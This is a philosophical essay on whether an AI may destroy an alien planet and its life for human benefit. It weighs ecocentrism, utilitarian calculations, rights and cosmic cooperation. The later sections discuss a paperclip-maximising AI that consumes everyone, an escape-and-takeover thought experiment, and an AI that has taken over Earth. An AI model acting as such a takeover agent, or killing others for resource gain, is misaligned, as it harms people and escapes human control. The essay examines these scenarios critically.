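Ecocentrists think that wholes such as species and ecosystems matter, as well as individual organisms. Many people would mourn a reef, for example, and not only for its animals, though hardly anyone mourns a single bacterium. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, whom Randolph and McKay quote, values nature for its "capacity to throw forward (pro-ject) all the storied natural history". On this view, even a planet covered in slime has value, because the slime is one stage of a process that may produce much more, as it did on Earth, which had only microbes for most of its history.

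*Greening the Universe* applies ecocentrism to the far future. It treats all instances of life and evolution as extraordinary. It also argues that ecocentrism is a sensible starting point because people today can't identify everything that will turn out to have value.

Randolph and McKay use what they call the cosmic Golden Rule to illustrate the value of what microbes might become. If powerful visitors looking for minerals had come to Earth several billion years ago and disrupted the life that was just beginning, humans might never have existed. We would want such visitors to leave early life alone, so we should do the same for life at our mercy.

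We are glad that nobody strip-mined the early Earth, but no human would have lost anything if somebody had, because no human would ever have existed. The only victims would have been the early microbes, and whether microbes can be victims is the point in dispute. The example is more useful for showing that microbes can have remarkable descendants, though they can also have miserable ones. Someone who values microbes for their descendants must therefore consider how those descendants would fare.

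Janna Thompson raised a different difficulty, which Randolph and McKay report as the "demarcation problem". She argued that where we draw a system's boundaries, and what we count as good or bad for it, depend too much on our own interests and point of view. For example, more than two billion years ago, microbes filled Earth's air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. We are inclined to say that this improved Earth's ecosystem rather than damaged it, but perhaps only because we breathe oxygen.

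An AI that wanted to manage an alien ecosystem would face this problem, since it would have to decide which changes were improvements. The problem is less serious for the claim that dismantling the planet would be bad for the ecosystem, because dismantling it would destroy the system wherever anyone drew its boundaries. But ecocentrists still have to explain why the loss matters. Persson finds it hard to see how anything could matter *to* an ecosystem. If nothing can, an ecosystem can't be wronged any more than a microbe can, though it might still have end value, as a painting does.

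### A planet nobody will ever see

Schwitzgebel's *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life* (2022) tests for this sort of value by comparing a sterile planet with one that has simple life, where either planet would be so far away that we would never interact with it. It also compares a universe containing only a sterile planet with one containing only a planet with simple life. Schwitzgebel thinks the planet or universe with life is better in itself, so destroying the life would make things worse.

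The philosopher G. E. Moore used a similar test in 1903, as Lamb recounts. Moore imagined two worlds that no human could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. But he thought unseen beauty had negligible value compared with being conscious of beauty. By 1912 he had changed his mind, and it seemed to him that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling.

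Moore's change of mind supports the suspicion that these tests measure only our taste. When we try to imagine a planet that nobody sees, we picture it and so become its observers. Schwitzgebel describes a universe with life on Europa as "more beautiful, more awesome and amazing". To check whether we are responding to life or to beauty, we could imagine a beautiful sterile planet, with rings and canyons, and an ugly living one, a brown ball under permanent cloud with a thin film of foul-smelling microbes. Anyone who now prefers the sterile planet was probably responding to beauty in the original test. Someone who still prefers the living one may value life itself, or may just find it more interesting.

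In the comments on the post, Garret Merriam says he loses the intuition once he stipulates that no sentient being will ever encounter the life or evolve from it. He thinks things can be valuable only *to* or *for* someone. Schwitzgebel replies that value depends on what well-informed, intelligent and social reasoners would agree on after long reflection in favourable conditions. He expects such reasoners to value complex, information-rich systems, and not only for their usefulness.

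If he is right, humans might value the alien microbes on reflection, but people who reflected for long enough might instead agree with Merriam. Schwitzgebel is also increasingly drawn to the view that everything that exists has intrinsic value, even ordinary rocks. On that view, the AI would destroy something valuable even if it took a dead planet, and the case for sparing the living one would depend on how much more valuable life is than rock.

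Alien organisms and ecosystems could still have value even if that value depends on our taste. People who think a painting is valuable only for its beauty still object when someone burns it.

### Life that began elsewhere

Alien microbes might closely resemble the ones we kill with kitchen spray. Milligan (2021), in *The Ethics of Biocontamination*, calls this "the parallel case" and asks how people who treat microbes on Earth as mere tools or pests can reasonably think that similar alien ones would matter for more than scientific reasons. In his view, two microbes with the same structure can have different histories and places in the world, which may give us reason to treat them differently. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a property inside the microbe that makes it precious, a kind of "invisible inner gold". He also finds it odd to ask whether Mars has rights, but easier to understand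 the question of whether it has integrity, which has to do with its unique structures and their history.

Part of the difference may also be that a kitchen spray kills some members of a vast population that soon grows back, whereas the AI would end an entire line of descent. But history doesn't always count in the aliens' favour. As Persson explains, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott's version of the land ethic, a form of ecocentrism, gives alien life no standing. It grounds our duties to other species in our kinship with them and our shared membership of Earth's ecological community. Life that began elsewhere would have neither connection to us.

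York (2005), in *Toward a Martian Land Ethic*, argues that this restriction makes sense only if ethics rests on self-interest, since humans need Earth's ecosystems, but not Martian ones, to survive. If living things have moral worth in themselves, it is arbitrary to protect them on only one planet. This seems right, and Callicott's appeal to kinship doesn't provide a much better reason for the restriction. People have special duties to their relatives, but they don't conclude that they owe strangers nothing.

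A "second genesis" is life that began independently of life on Earth and has a different biochemistry. In a paper on whether such life deserves special respect, the NASA planetary scientist Chris McKay and the ethicist Richard Randolph argue that it would have the same intrinsic value as any other life, and added instrumental value because of what researchers could learn from it. They also point out that, to Martians, life on Earth would be the second genesis. If a separate origin gave life more intrinsic value, we and the Martians would each have to rank the other's biosphere above our own, which suggests that the extra value comes from being new to someone.

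Rarity seems similar. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that the first planet of microbes we found would seem incredibly valuable, but the thousandth would not. This would explain why people might accept killing a few microbes as samples but not killing them all. Schwitzgebel thinks rarity is important but isn't all that matters. Finding another such planet would reduce how much we could learn from each of the others and how surprising they would be, but it would be strange if it also reduced the worth of the microbes on them.

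But being interesting can be a reason to value something for its own sake. Persson expects that many people would value alien life this way because it is so different from anything on Earth. He thinks this can explain why it is reasonable to kill Earth bacteria on a spacecraft before sending it to Mars. People value Martian microbes more than the Earth bacteria, even though the Earth bacteria don't have lower moral status.

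Persson adds that if you value something and I don't, I still have a reason to protect it, because *you* have moral standing. The microbes could get some protection from a small group of humans who love them, even if everyone else is indifferent. Similarly, if a C civilisation on the next planet had revered the microbes' green glow for ten thousand years, destroying them would wrong the C aliens. But the planet as described has no such admirers, so the microbes get little protection from Persson's argument until someone starts to care about them.

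### Knowledge and the value of waiting

The biologist wants to spare the planet because of what humans could learn from it. Life on Earth probably has a single origin, so biologists can't tell which of its features all life must have and which are accidents. One independent example could help them tell the difference, and the AI would destroy it permanently.

*Option value* is what an agent gains by delaying an irreversible act while it can still learn whether the act is a good idea. Suppose the planet's energy is worth 100 to humans if the AI dismantles it now. A century of study would reveal whether the living planet is worth 300 to them, perhaps because its microbes keep producing medicines that no chemist can copy, or worth nothing. The AI thinks there is a 20% chance that it is worth 300. If the AI waits and then dismantles the planet, the energy is worth only 90, because humans have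 gone without it for a century.

| Choice | Planet worth 300 alive (20%) | Planet worth nothing alive (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle it now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never dismantle it | 300 | 0 | 60 |
| Study it for a century, then decide | 300 | 90 | 132 |

Waiting is better than either of the first two choices, because the AI can keep the planet if it proves valuable and dismantle it if it doesn't. If the AI considered only the first two, it would dismantle the planet. If it waited the century and learned nothing, the best it could get would be 90. The information raises that to 132, a gain of 42. The delay reduces the value by 10, so waiting is better than acting now by 32.

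Waiting can be worthwhile even when the chance of a discovery is small. At 5%, it has an expected value of 100.5, slightly better than dismantling the planet immediately. But even at 20%, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the loss from delay exceeds 50, or half the benefit. If people would die without the energy this year, the AI couldn't use this calculation to justify a century of research.

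Several proposed rules for space exploration would require this kind of delay. In 2002 Margaret Race and Randolph proposed that explorers should respect an extraterrestrial ecosystem and not substantially or irreparably alter it. Randolph and McKay would require a period of observation without contact before anyone took samples, so that researchers could learn what the organisms need. After that they would allow some killing if it was proportionate and didn't threaten the long-term survival of a species or ecosystem.

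Suppose, however, that the AI could record every organism on the planet down to the last atom. Biologists could then study the record indefinitely. If the AI could also rebuild the planet from the record, the destruction would be reversible, and the only option value in leaving the planet intact would be avoiding the work of rebuilding it.

It is hard to know whether the record is perfect. Somebody who stuffed a dodo in the seventeenth century could have measured every feather and still not recorded its DNA, because nobody knew that DNA existed. An AI might record every molecule on the planet but miss some slow exchange between the microbes and the rock beneath them, and discover the gap only when the rebuilt microbes died. It could test the record by first rebuilding a small part of the biosphere elsewhere. If the copy thrived for a thousand years, the biologist would have little reason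 left to object.

The hiker would still object if he valued the planet's history. A rebuilt biosphere would contain the same organisms, but it would not have evolved on that planet over billions of years, just as a perfect forgery looks like the original painting but was not made by the artist. A biocentrist would also point out that a record does not help the organisms the AI kills.

### Beautiful planets with miserable animals

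The value of an ecosystem can conflict with the welfare of the animals in it. Suppose the planet has a marvelous ecosystem of interlocking species, but nearly all its B aliens die in pain soon after hatching. Could the value of that ecosystem justify leaving them to suffer?

Soryl and Sandberg (2025) note in *To seed or not to seed* that biocentric theories support spreading life to other planets, despite the worry about wild animal suffering. Many ecocentrists would likewise leave an existing planet of suffering animals alone. They don't regard predators, parasites and early deaths as faults in an otherwise good system, because these shaped the species they admire. Persson explains that some ecocentrists would sacrifice sentient individuals to save a species, and that for them a member of a rare species can count for more than a member of a common one, even if only the common one can feel.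 Conservationists who shoot goats on an island to save a rare plant seem to act on a similar view. Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, called this kind of thinking "environmental fascism".

Animal ethicists reply that the B aliens bear all the suffering that the marvel depends on and gain nothing from it. If a painting kept its colours only as long as someone whipped a dog in the next room, hardly anyone would think that its beauty justified the whipping, however great the painting was. Persson makes a similar comparison with bullfighting. The bull's interest in not being slaughtered is probably of the utmost importance to the bull, while the spectators' interest in watching matters less to them, and they could find other entertainment. People who enjoy the thought of a wild alien planet are rather like the spectators, except that they don't cause the suffering.

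An ecocentrist could answer that an ecosystem's value doesn't depend on anyone's enjoyment. But humans don't accept this as a reason to leave other humans in misery. Randolph and McKay, who think every organism has intrinsic value, describe exterminating malaria-carrying mosquitoes as a necessary form of predation. If a child's malaria is enough reason to interfere with an ecosystem, a B alien's equal pain should be too, unless its pain counts for less.

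This argument supports helping the B aliens, not destroying them. Doctors trying to end malaria target the mosquitoes or the parasite and leave the forest standing, and an AI could likewise preserve much of the ecosystem by reducing the size of the aliens' broods. The ecosystem's value is then a reason to choose the gentlest remedy that works. It becomes a reason to leave the animals in misery only if no remedy would keep the ecosystem going, and in that case the animal ethicists seem to have the better argument.

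### Microbes against a large human need

Now suppose that the planet has only microbes, that many people will die unless the AI takes the planet's energy, and that no lifeless planet could supply the energy instead.

The biologist's reasons for protecting the microbes would last only until she had learned enough. In The Conversation, Smith considers a case in which scientists have answered their most pressing questions about microbes on Mars, and strip-mining or remaking the planet would greatly benefit humanity. He argues that humans should come first because we clearly have obligations to serve human interests, while it is unclear whether microbes have any moral value apart from their usefulness. He calls this priority close to a "slam dunk", though he would seek a compromise where possible and doesn't think it allows people to do whatever they want to Mars.

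Smith's opponents include the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that if there is life on Mars, "Mars then belongs to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes." McKay, whom Smith quotes, went further, saying that Martian life has a right to continue its existence even if its extinction would benefit life on Earth, and that humans should help it spread across Mars. Such a right would strongly protect the microbes, but it is hard to see why a being to which nothing matters would have it, and harder still to explain to a dying person why it should prevail.

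McKay's later paper with Randolph is less strict. They discuss Smith's example in which he, his son and his dog Cleo are dying of thirst in a lifeboat. They agree with Smith that the dog would have to go overboard, but only as a last resort, and add that Earth would still have plenty of dogs. Their ethic would let humans kill *some* alien microbes to meet a need. It gives no clear answer about killing all of them. There would not be plenty of others left, which counts against the killing, but the humans in our case need the energy to survive, so the killing is not discretionary.

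Many biocentrists allow humans to destroy other life to meet their own needs. Some environmental philosophers restrict this permission to "vital needs", and Lynch and Wells report that critics suspect this exception brings human-centredness back in. Lynch and Wells think another reading is more chilling. If nature's claims are independent of human interests and we take them seriously in practice, there is no guarantee that a vital human need will always outweigh them. Biocentrists could avoid this result by giving microbes less standing than humans, but Persson points out that they would then have to explain the difference, since a human doesn't seem to be more alive than a plant.

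The case for saving the people is much simpler if the microbes have end value but no standing. A museum guard may burn a masterpiece to keep a visitor from freezing to death, because only the visitor has a claim against him. But he shouldn't burn it to make the room a little warmer. Similarly, the value of alien microbes could be a good reason for people to use less energy or pay more to get it elsewhere, without being a good reason to let anyone die.

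The AI might be able to save the people and some of the microbes by moving a colony of the microbes to another world before it dismantled the planet. This would preserve the line of descent and most of what biologists wanted to study. It wouldn't satisfy someone who valued every microbe, because most would die, and it might not satisfy an ecocentrist either. Persson notes that ecocentrists tend to regard zoo animals more as artefacts than as real animals, and they might think the same of microbes in a colony built by an AI.

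## Whether human benefit can justify killing aliens

Suppose the aliens have moral standing, want to go on living, and occupy a planet that would be very useful to humans. A defender of the AI could argue that humans would gain more from the planet than the aliens would lose. The defender can count everyone's good equally in this comparison, so the argument doesn't depend on special loyalty to humans.

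### Counting everyone's good equally

In *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, Baum (2010) calls an ethical view universalist if it gives the same thing the same value whoever has it. Traditional utilitarians are universalists about well-being, but someone could instead be a universalist about healthy ecosystems. On Earth we associate such impartiality with peace. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) think this is because humans are all fairly similar, so conflict makes nearly everyone less happy. Aliens could be different enough that an impartial judge would want one species to be replaced by the other.

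Baum names four factors that affect how an encounter between two civilisations turns out:

1. whether they use the same resources to produce whatever they value
2. whether they value the same things
3. whether they are equally efficient at producing those things
4. whether one of them can destroy the other

If the aliens live on hydrogen in the clouds of a giant planet that humans don't want, the two sides can ignore each other or cooperate. If both need the same planet for different purposes, they may fight over it. If they agree about what is valuable but one side produces it more efficiently, the other may have a reason to sacrifice itself.

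Suppose humans value happiness and aliens value flourishing ecosystems, but the aliens are better at being happy and humans are better at looking after ecosystems. Each civilisation would want to make room for the other, and Baum (2016) says in *The Ethics of Outer Space* that they might compete to be the first to destroy themselves.

In our case, humans want the planet the aliens live on, and the AI has all the power. If well-being is what matters, the calculation depends on how efficiently humans and aliens turn energy into well-being. Suppose that Earth and the alien planet each supply 10 units of energy a year, and that humans turn each unit into 3 units of well-being. The table gives the total well-being per year for two kinds of alien.

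| Who uses the energy | Aliens get 2 from each unit | Aliens get 5 from each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each species keeps its own planet | 50 | 80 |
| Humans use both planets | 60 | 60 |
| Aliens use both planets | 40 | 100 |

With the less efficient aliens, the total is highest if humans take both planets. Even if killing the aliens caused a one-time loss of 1,000 units, the extra 10 units a year would make up for it in a century. With the more efficient aliens, the same rule requires humans to hand over Earth. Baum accepts this, though he admits it may sound absurd for humanity to destroy itself to make room for happier aliens. He calls it a sacrifice for the greater good. An AI that would take the aliens' planet in the first case and keep Earth for humans in the second isn't counting everyone's good equally.

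Sharing energy produces the greatest total benefit if the energy goes to people who already exist, because each extra unit helps a person less, just as a tenth blanket helps less than the first. But energy can also support additional people, and each of them benefits as much from their first unit as anyone else does.

The calculation doesn't justify destroying aliens whenever it would be convenient. Baum would save a typical human's life before a chicken's, but he opposes making a chicken suffer immensely for a meal when a good vegan one is available. Likewise, the AI shouldn't kill animal-like B aliens for energy it could get elsewhere. Baum also notes that Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's radiation. If the alien planet gets a similar share of its star's light, humans could spare it and still collect nearly all the rest. Proportionally, that sacrifice equals a little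 over a second of an 80-year life. But a strict maximiser would still take the planet's share, because the total would be slightly higher.

A universalist also can't assume that saving humanity justifies any harm. The forum post *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* considers the common argument that human extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent the good that future humans could do. If billions of other civilisations could settle the galaxy instead, and the good they do counts too, humanity's future makes little difference to the total. The same is true of any one alien civilisation, so this argument gives little reason to spare the aliens either.

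### The utility monster

Many philosophers think that results like these discredit the calculation. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that always gains far more well-being from our sacrifices than we lose by making them. If only total well-being matters, we should let it eat us all. An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2022) explains that he used the monster to criticise a theory with no room for the idea that persons are inviolable. Baum adds that if very happy aliens could exist, the monster is not merely hypothetical.

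Humans could be the utility monsters on the alien planet. The post *Humans are utility monsters* describes one monster and a million others with less developed brains, who must do everything for its sake. It then multiplies the numbers of monsters and victims by nine billion. If the original arrangement was repugnant, increasing both numbers in the same proportion shouldn't improve it. Humans who took the planet because they could feel more than the B aliens would be relying on the same kind of superiority.

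In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell doubts that the utility monster is such a serious problem for utilitarians. He can't imagine anyone being so happy that their happiness outweighs the lives of everybody else, and there may be an upper limit to how well a life can go. Perhaps when we try to imagine the monster, we only picture someone somewhat happier than ourselves. Feeding everyone to that creature would be wrong even by utilitarian standards, because total happiness would fall.

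Chappell then imagines a monster that starts out in terrible pain, can't die, and will live for an enormously long time. We have unowned resources to distribute, and anything that would give a human a week's relief from mild suffering would give the monster a year's relief from agony. Chappell thinks it plausible that we should give the monster everything, so one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's. We may react differently to the two monsters because we think benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, a view called *prioritarianism*.

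In the AI's case, it therefore matters how well off the humans already are. If they are comfortable, they resemble Nozick's monster, and a prioritarian would give little weight to making them happier still. But if a disease kept every human in agony and only the planet's energy could cure it, humans would be more like Chappell's monster.

The planet would still not be an unowned resource. Chappell also considers taking things that people already have, even if they die as a result. He grants that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious here, but thinks it remains defensible. He asks why the monster should suffer just because we happen to possess what it needs. The question is fair when applied to a warehouse full of medicine, but much less persuasive when applied to somebody's body or the only planet they can live on.

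### Rights against being killed

Nozick thought that people have rights that limit what others may do to them, even to bring about more good. He called these limits *side constraints*. A person may sensibly have a tooth pulled today to avoid worse pain next month, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. When the AI kills an alien to make humans happier, the alien gets nothing in return. If we add up the well-being of the alien and the humans, we overlook that they are different individuals, each with one life.

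A defender might say that the AI merely removes an obstacle, since it has no use for the aliens themselves. The philosopher Philippa Foot described two rescues that make this excuse hard to accept. In one, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can't stop to help someone else in danger. In the other, a man lies trapped on the only road, and the driver can reach the five only by running him over. Most people think the driver may leave the one person in the first case but may not run over the man in the second, even though the man is only an obstacle and the driver would be glad to find the road empty.

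The rescues also show the difference between killing and failing to benefit. If the AI leaves the planet alone, humans are no worse off than if it had never found the planet. If some of them then die for lack of energy, the AI has failed to save them but has not killed them. People usually have a much stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved, especially when saving them means killing someone else. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will point out that a person who is not saved ends up dead, as does a person who is killed.

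It is less clear that the B aliens have such a right. In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick asks whether you may snap your fingers to music if doing so would kill 10,000 contented, unowned cows. Presumably you may not, so animals count for something. One position, which Nozick calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", gives them less protection than people. Under this position, the AI could kill B aliens whenever the total benefit was large enough, but it could not kill C aliens for the same reason.

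This position permits too much, because it would allow an AI to torture one B alien for a year to spare enough humans a mild itch. At least some limits on what we may do for a greater total benefit should therefore probably apply to animals too. Nozick also asks whether beings from another galaxy could rank above us as people think we rank above animals. If they did, it might be wrong to sacrifice humans for one another but permissible to sacrifice them for those beings.

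Utilitarians can have practical reasons for respecting rights. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* points out that even a painless murder would frighten everyone who heard about it, and that frightened people find it harder to trade or form close relationships. These reasons give the aliens little protection, because if the AI killed them all at once, none would be left to feel afraid. Humans would have less to fear than if the victims were human, although they might wonder what the AI would do to them for a large enough gain in total welfare.

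### Self-defence, necessity and atrocity

Most people who believe in a right not to be killed accept some exceptions. The case already rules out self-defence, and the AI couldn't plead it even if the aliens fought back when it began to dismantle their planet, just as a burglar can't plead it against a householder who resists. The possibility that the aliens might become dangerous one day isn't enough to justify killing them either. Baum and colleagues imagine aliens who destroy humanity because its rapid expansion might eventually threaten other civilisations. Few humans would think this justified killing humanity.

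*Necessity* comes closer, since people may sometimes break a rule to avoid a disaster, as when the backpacker burns the cabin's furniture in a blizzard. But the backpacker destroys only property. In 1884 three English sailors and a cabin boy, Richard Parker, were adrift in a lifeboat after their yacht sank. Two of the sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed the boy, who was already very ill, so that the survivors could eat him. An English court held that necessity was no defence to murder, though the government reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. Many people feel sorry for the sailors but still think the boy had a right to live.

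Necessity also requires that there be no alternative. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that interstellar civilisations should have ample space for at least thousands of years, so they wouldn't need to antagonise younger species. If the AI can get its energy from an empty planetary system, it can't plead necessity, however badly humans need the energy.

Stopping an atrocity can also justify force, as with the baby-eating aliens, but only as much as it takes to protect the victims. This exception doesn't depend on human benefit, so it wouldn't allow the AI to take the planet afterwards.

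### Whether the right has a limit

Consequentialists object that respecting an absolute right would sometimes have terrible results. Baum imagines a case in which torturing one person would spare many others from torture. He says that torture, however deplorable, should not be categorically forbidden, "nor should anything else." The AI might similarly face a choice between killing one alien and letting every human die.

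We can accept Baum's point without accepting the destruction of the planet, because his example weighs torture against more torture, whereas the AI may be weighing an alien civilisation's existence against greater comfort for humans. Many philosophers think the right not to be killed can be overridden only when the stakes are high enough. On this view, the AI may not kill an innocent alien for a somewhat better total outcome, but it may do so to prevent a catastrophe vastly worse than the killing. Nozick left open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

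Suppose the AI may kill one innocent being only if this saves at least a thousand others. If ten billion C aliens live on the planet, the AI would have to save ten trillion people to justify killing them all. Only about a hundred billion humans have ever lived, so even saving everyone on Earth wouldn't be enough.

A threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary to say that 1,000 lives are enough and 999 are not. Nobody knows the precise speed at which driving past a school becomes reckless, but 200 kilometres an hour is clearly too fast. Similarly, any threshold that gave the aliens much protection would rule out killing a whole civilisation for comfort, or even to save an equal number of humans.

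Future people are a more serious difficulty. Baum quotes an estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that every century of delay in colonising space loses 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> human lifetimes, or more than 10<sup>37</sup> a second. If all these lives count as lives the AI could save, even a brief delay to human expansion would be bad enough to pass any ordinary threshold. The right would then protect the aliens only when humans lost almost nothing by respecting it.

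A believer in rights should answer that only people who would otherwise die count towards the threshold, because someone who never exists has no life to lose. Baum would disagree, because he values a good life equally wherever and whenever it occurs. So the aliens' safety may depend less on the exact threshold than on whether the possible happiness of people who don't yet exist can justify killing living beings.

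### Being nicer than Clippy

The argument so far has treated rights as limits on the pursuit of good results. Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* considers what kind of agent would not kill strangers even without such limits. Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which uses everyone's atoms to do it.

Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would act much like a paperclip maximizer. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so the utilitarian would have a reason to turn them into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Most people prefer pleasure to paperclips, but both agents kill everyone to make room for what they like. An AI that kills aliens and uses their matter to make humans happier behaves the same way.

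Carlsmith thinks that humans at their best are different because they are nice, meaning they treat what others want, such as the aliens' wish not to be killed, as a reason in itself. He thinks a nice agent would refrain from killing or enslaving the aliens and would help them on their own terms when it could do so with few resources. He doesn't think we should simply satisfy as many preferences as possible, partly because some people are sadists.

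In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky asks Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer owned by extremely slow-moving aliens. The aliens want a very different society from the one Fridman would want, and they have something like factory farms. Fridman could take over their world, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that Fridman is presumably nice and wouldn't slaughter all the aliens while escaping. Fridman eventually agrees.

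Carlsmith notices that Yudkowsky tries to make a takeover tempting by mentioning the suffering in the aliens' society, rather than their inefficient use of atoms. Among the peaceful paperclip-makers, Fridman would have no atrocity to stop, though Carlsmith says Fridman might leave for another planet. The AI is in a similar position, except that it isn't a prisoner and can leave at any time.

To explain what niceness allows, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat others kindly, and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but it's no more their business than somebody else's stamp collection. Now suppose the group gradually becomes the most powerful on Earth by working harder and trading fairly. Everyone else keeps a comfortable home, but most of the galaxies eventually become paperclips. Carlsmith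 thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but it would still be very different from murdering the neighbours and taking their houses.

He therefore distinguishes between defending yourself against an aggressor, competing for things that nobody owns, and becoming an aggressor. If the AI and the C aliens both want an empty planetary system, the AI may try to get there first. Getting there first may even be important if the aliens would fill the system with something worthless. But the AI becomes an aggressor if it dismantles the planet they live on, and a preference for human happiness over alien paperclips doesn't justify that.

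### Where the aliens' boundaries lie

The aliens could hardly claim every star they can see, but they might have a good claim to the moon that raises their tides. Carlsmith admits that such questions about ownership are difficult. He wonders whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor people who prefer staples.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose a compromise in which humans would preserve Earth and its vicinity for the life that already exists there, and use the rest of the cosmos to produce as much value as possible. Aliens could reasonably ask for the same protection for their own home and its vicinity. We might disagree about how large that vicinity is, but it would surely include the place where they live.

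The B aliens are a harder case, because they can't claim territory, make agreements or ask the AI to leave. Carlsmith's emphasis on cooperation helps the D aliens more, since a creature that can't understand an agreement wouldn't be a good partner even if it were well armed. But niceness also involves responding to what others want, and a B alien that struggles to get away from the AI plainly wants something. Infants can't state their claims either, and adults don't treat this as permission to sell an infant's home. An adult who cares about the infant speaks for it, and someone could do the same for the B aliens.

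This argument is weaker than the one for the C aliens, because a B alien may want food and safety without having any view about who owns the planet. Moving it to an equally good habitat might therefore respect everything it wants, while moving a C civilisation without its consent would not. Neither argument protects microbes, because they don't want anything.

### What humans would want from stronger aliens

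Baum and colleagues point out that people have had radio for only about a century, so any civilisation we meet will probably be older and more powerful than ours. If stronger civilisations are permitted to kill weaker ones whenever they benefit, humans are more likely to be the victims than the killers.

*Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests in its abstract that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. Most humans wouldn't want happier beings to dismantle Earth, so the rule gives them a reason to spare the aliens. But a universalist who sincerely thought that humans *should* give way to happier beings could destroy the aliens and still apply the rule consistently.

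Reciprocity can also mean a bargain in which each side leaves the other alone because both could do harm. Such a bargain doesn't protect the aliens, because they can't hurt the AI. The philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us, and thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* suggests treating Hume's theory as an account of when people actually obey moral limits. Read that way, it explains a great deal, including how European settlers treated the native peoples of North America and Australia, but it doesn't show that those peoples deserved no protection.

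Trade might give the strong a selfish reason to spare the weak. *MAD with Aliens?* appeals to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it gives her more time for surgery. But Baum says we can no more count on trading with advanced aliens than chickens can count on trading with us. Even if trade is possible, taking the aliens' resources may be more profitable. If the aliens' work is worth 5 units a year to humans and their planet's energy is worth 100, a selfish AI would rather take the energy than trade.

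### The cosmic host

A more powerful third party might want humans to spare the aliens. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or whoever runs our world if it is a simulation. One reason to expect such a host is that the universe may be infinite, in which case it probably contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. These civilisations may have developed shared norms, as countries have with the Geneva Conventions.

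Bostrom thinks we would have moral and prudential reasons to follow these norms. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. The host might also know more about morality than we do, or be able to reward and punish us. Bostrom therefore wants any superintelligent AI that humans build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on getting its own way.

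A good cosmic citizen seems unlikely to burn an inhabited planet for fuel, and humans might not lose much if an AI spared the planet. Bostrom observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. This suggests that we value additional galaxies far less than the first, so we could probably do without one planet.

But the host's norms might not protect the aliens. Bostrom mentions several ways of weighing preferences, such as giving each civilisation one vote or giving more powerful civilisations more votes. He says we shouldn't insist on the method that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another. If votes depend on power, the host could favour strong civilisations and let them do as they like to weak ones. The post *What can we say about the cosmic host* also argues that the idea of a cosmic host relies on poorly supported assumptions, such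 as that advanced minds will come to think alike. An AI that doesn't know whether the host exists or what it wants has little reason to change its plans on the host's account.

### Cooperating with distant civilisations

The draft essay *Implications of ECL* discusses a way to cooperate with civilisations too far away for us ever to contact. ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", an idea Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017. A large enough universe contains many agents who reason much as we do. If we decide to give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they have made a similar decision about ours, although we didn't cause their decision. We therefore have a reason to help them if we care about what happens in distant places. For example, if humans love music and a distant civilisation loves forests, our AI might preserve a forest in the expectation that theirs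 would preserve some music.

The author acknowledges that this argument is speculative and would be surprised if it required us to care about a random alien civilisation's values more than half as much as our own.

It also protects the values that other decision-makers hold, which may not include those of the aliens on the planet. The B aliens don't make decisions based on such arguments, so helping them is no evidence that they will help anyone. A C civilisation that has never considered cooperating with distant strangers may be in the same position. The essay considers whether this kind of reasoning could lead an AI that had taken over Earth to spare humanity. It concludes that this would require some distant agent to value preserving young civilisations more than the other things an AI could do with the same resources. The C aliens would need such an agent too. If most distant civilisations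 would prefer the AI to use the planet's energy for something else, the argument would favour dismantling the planet.
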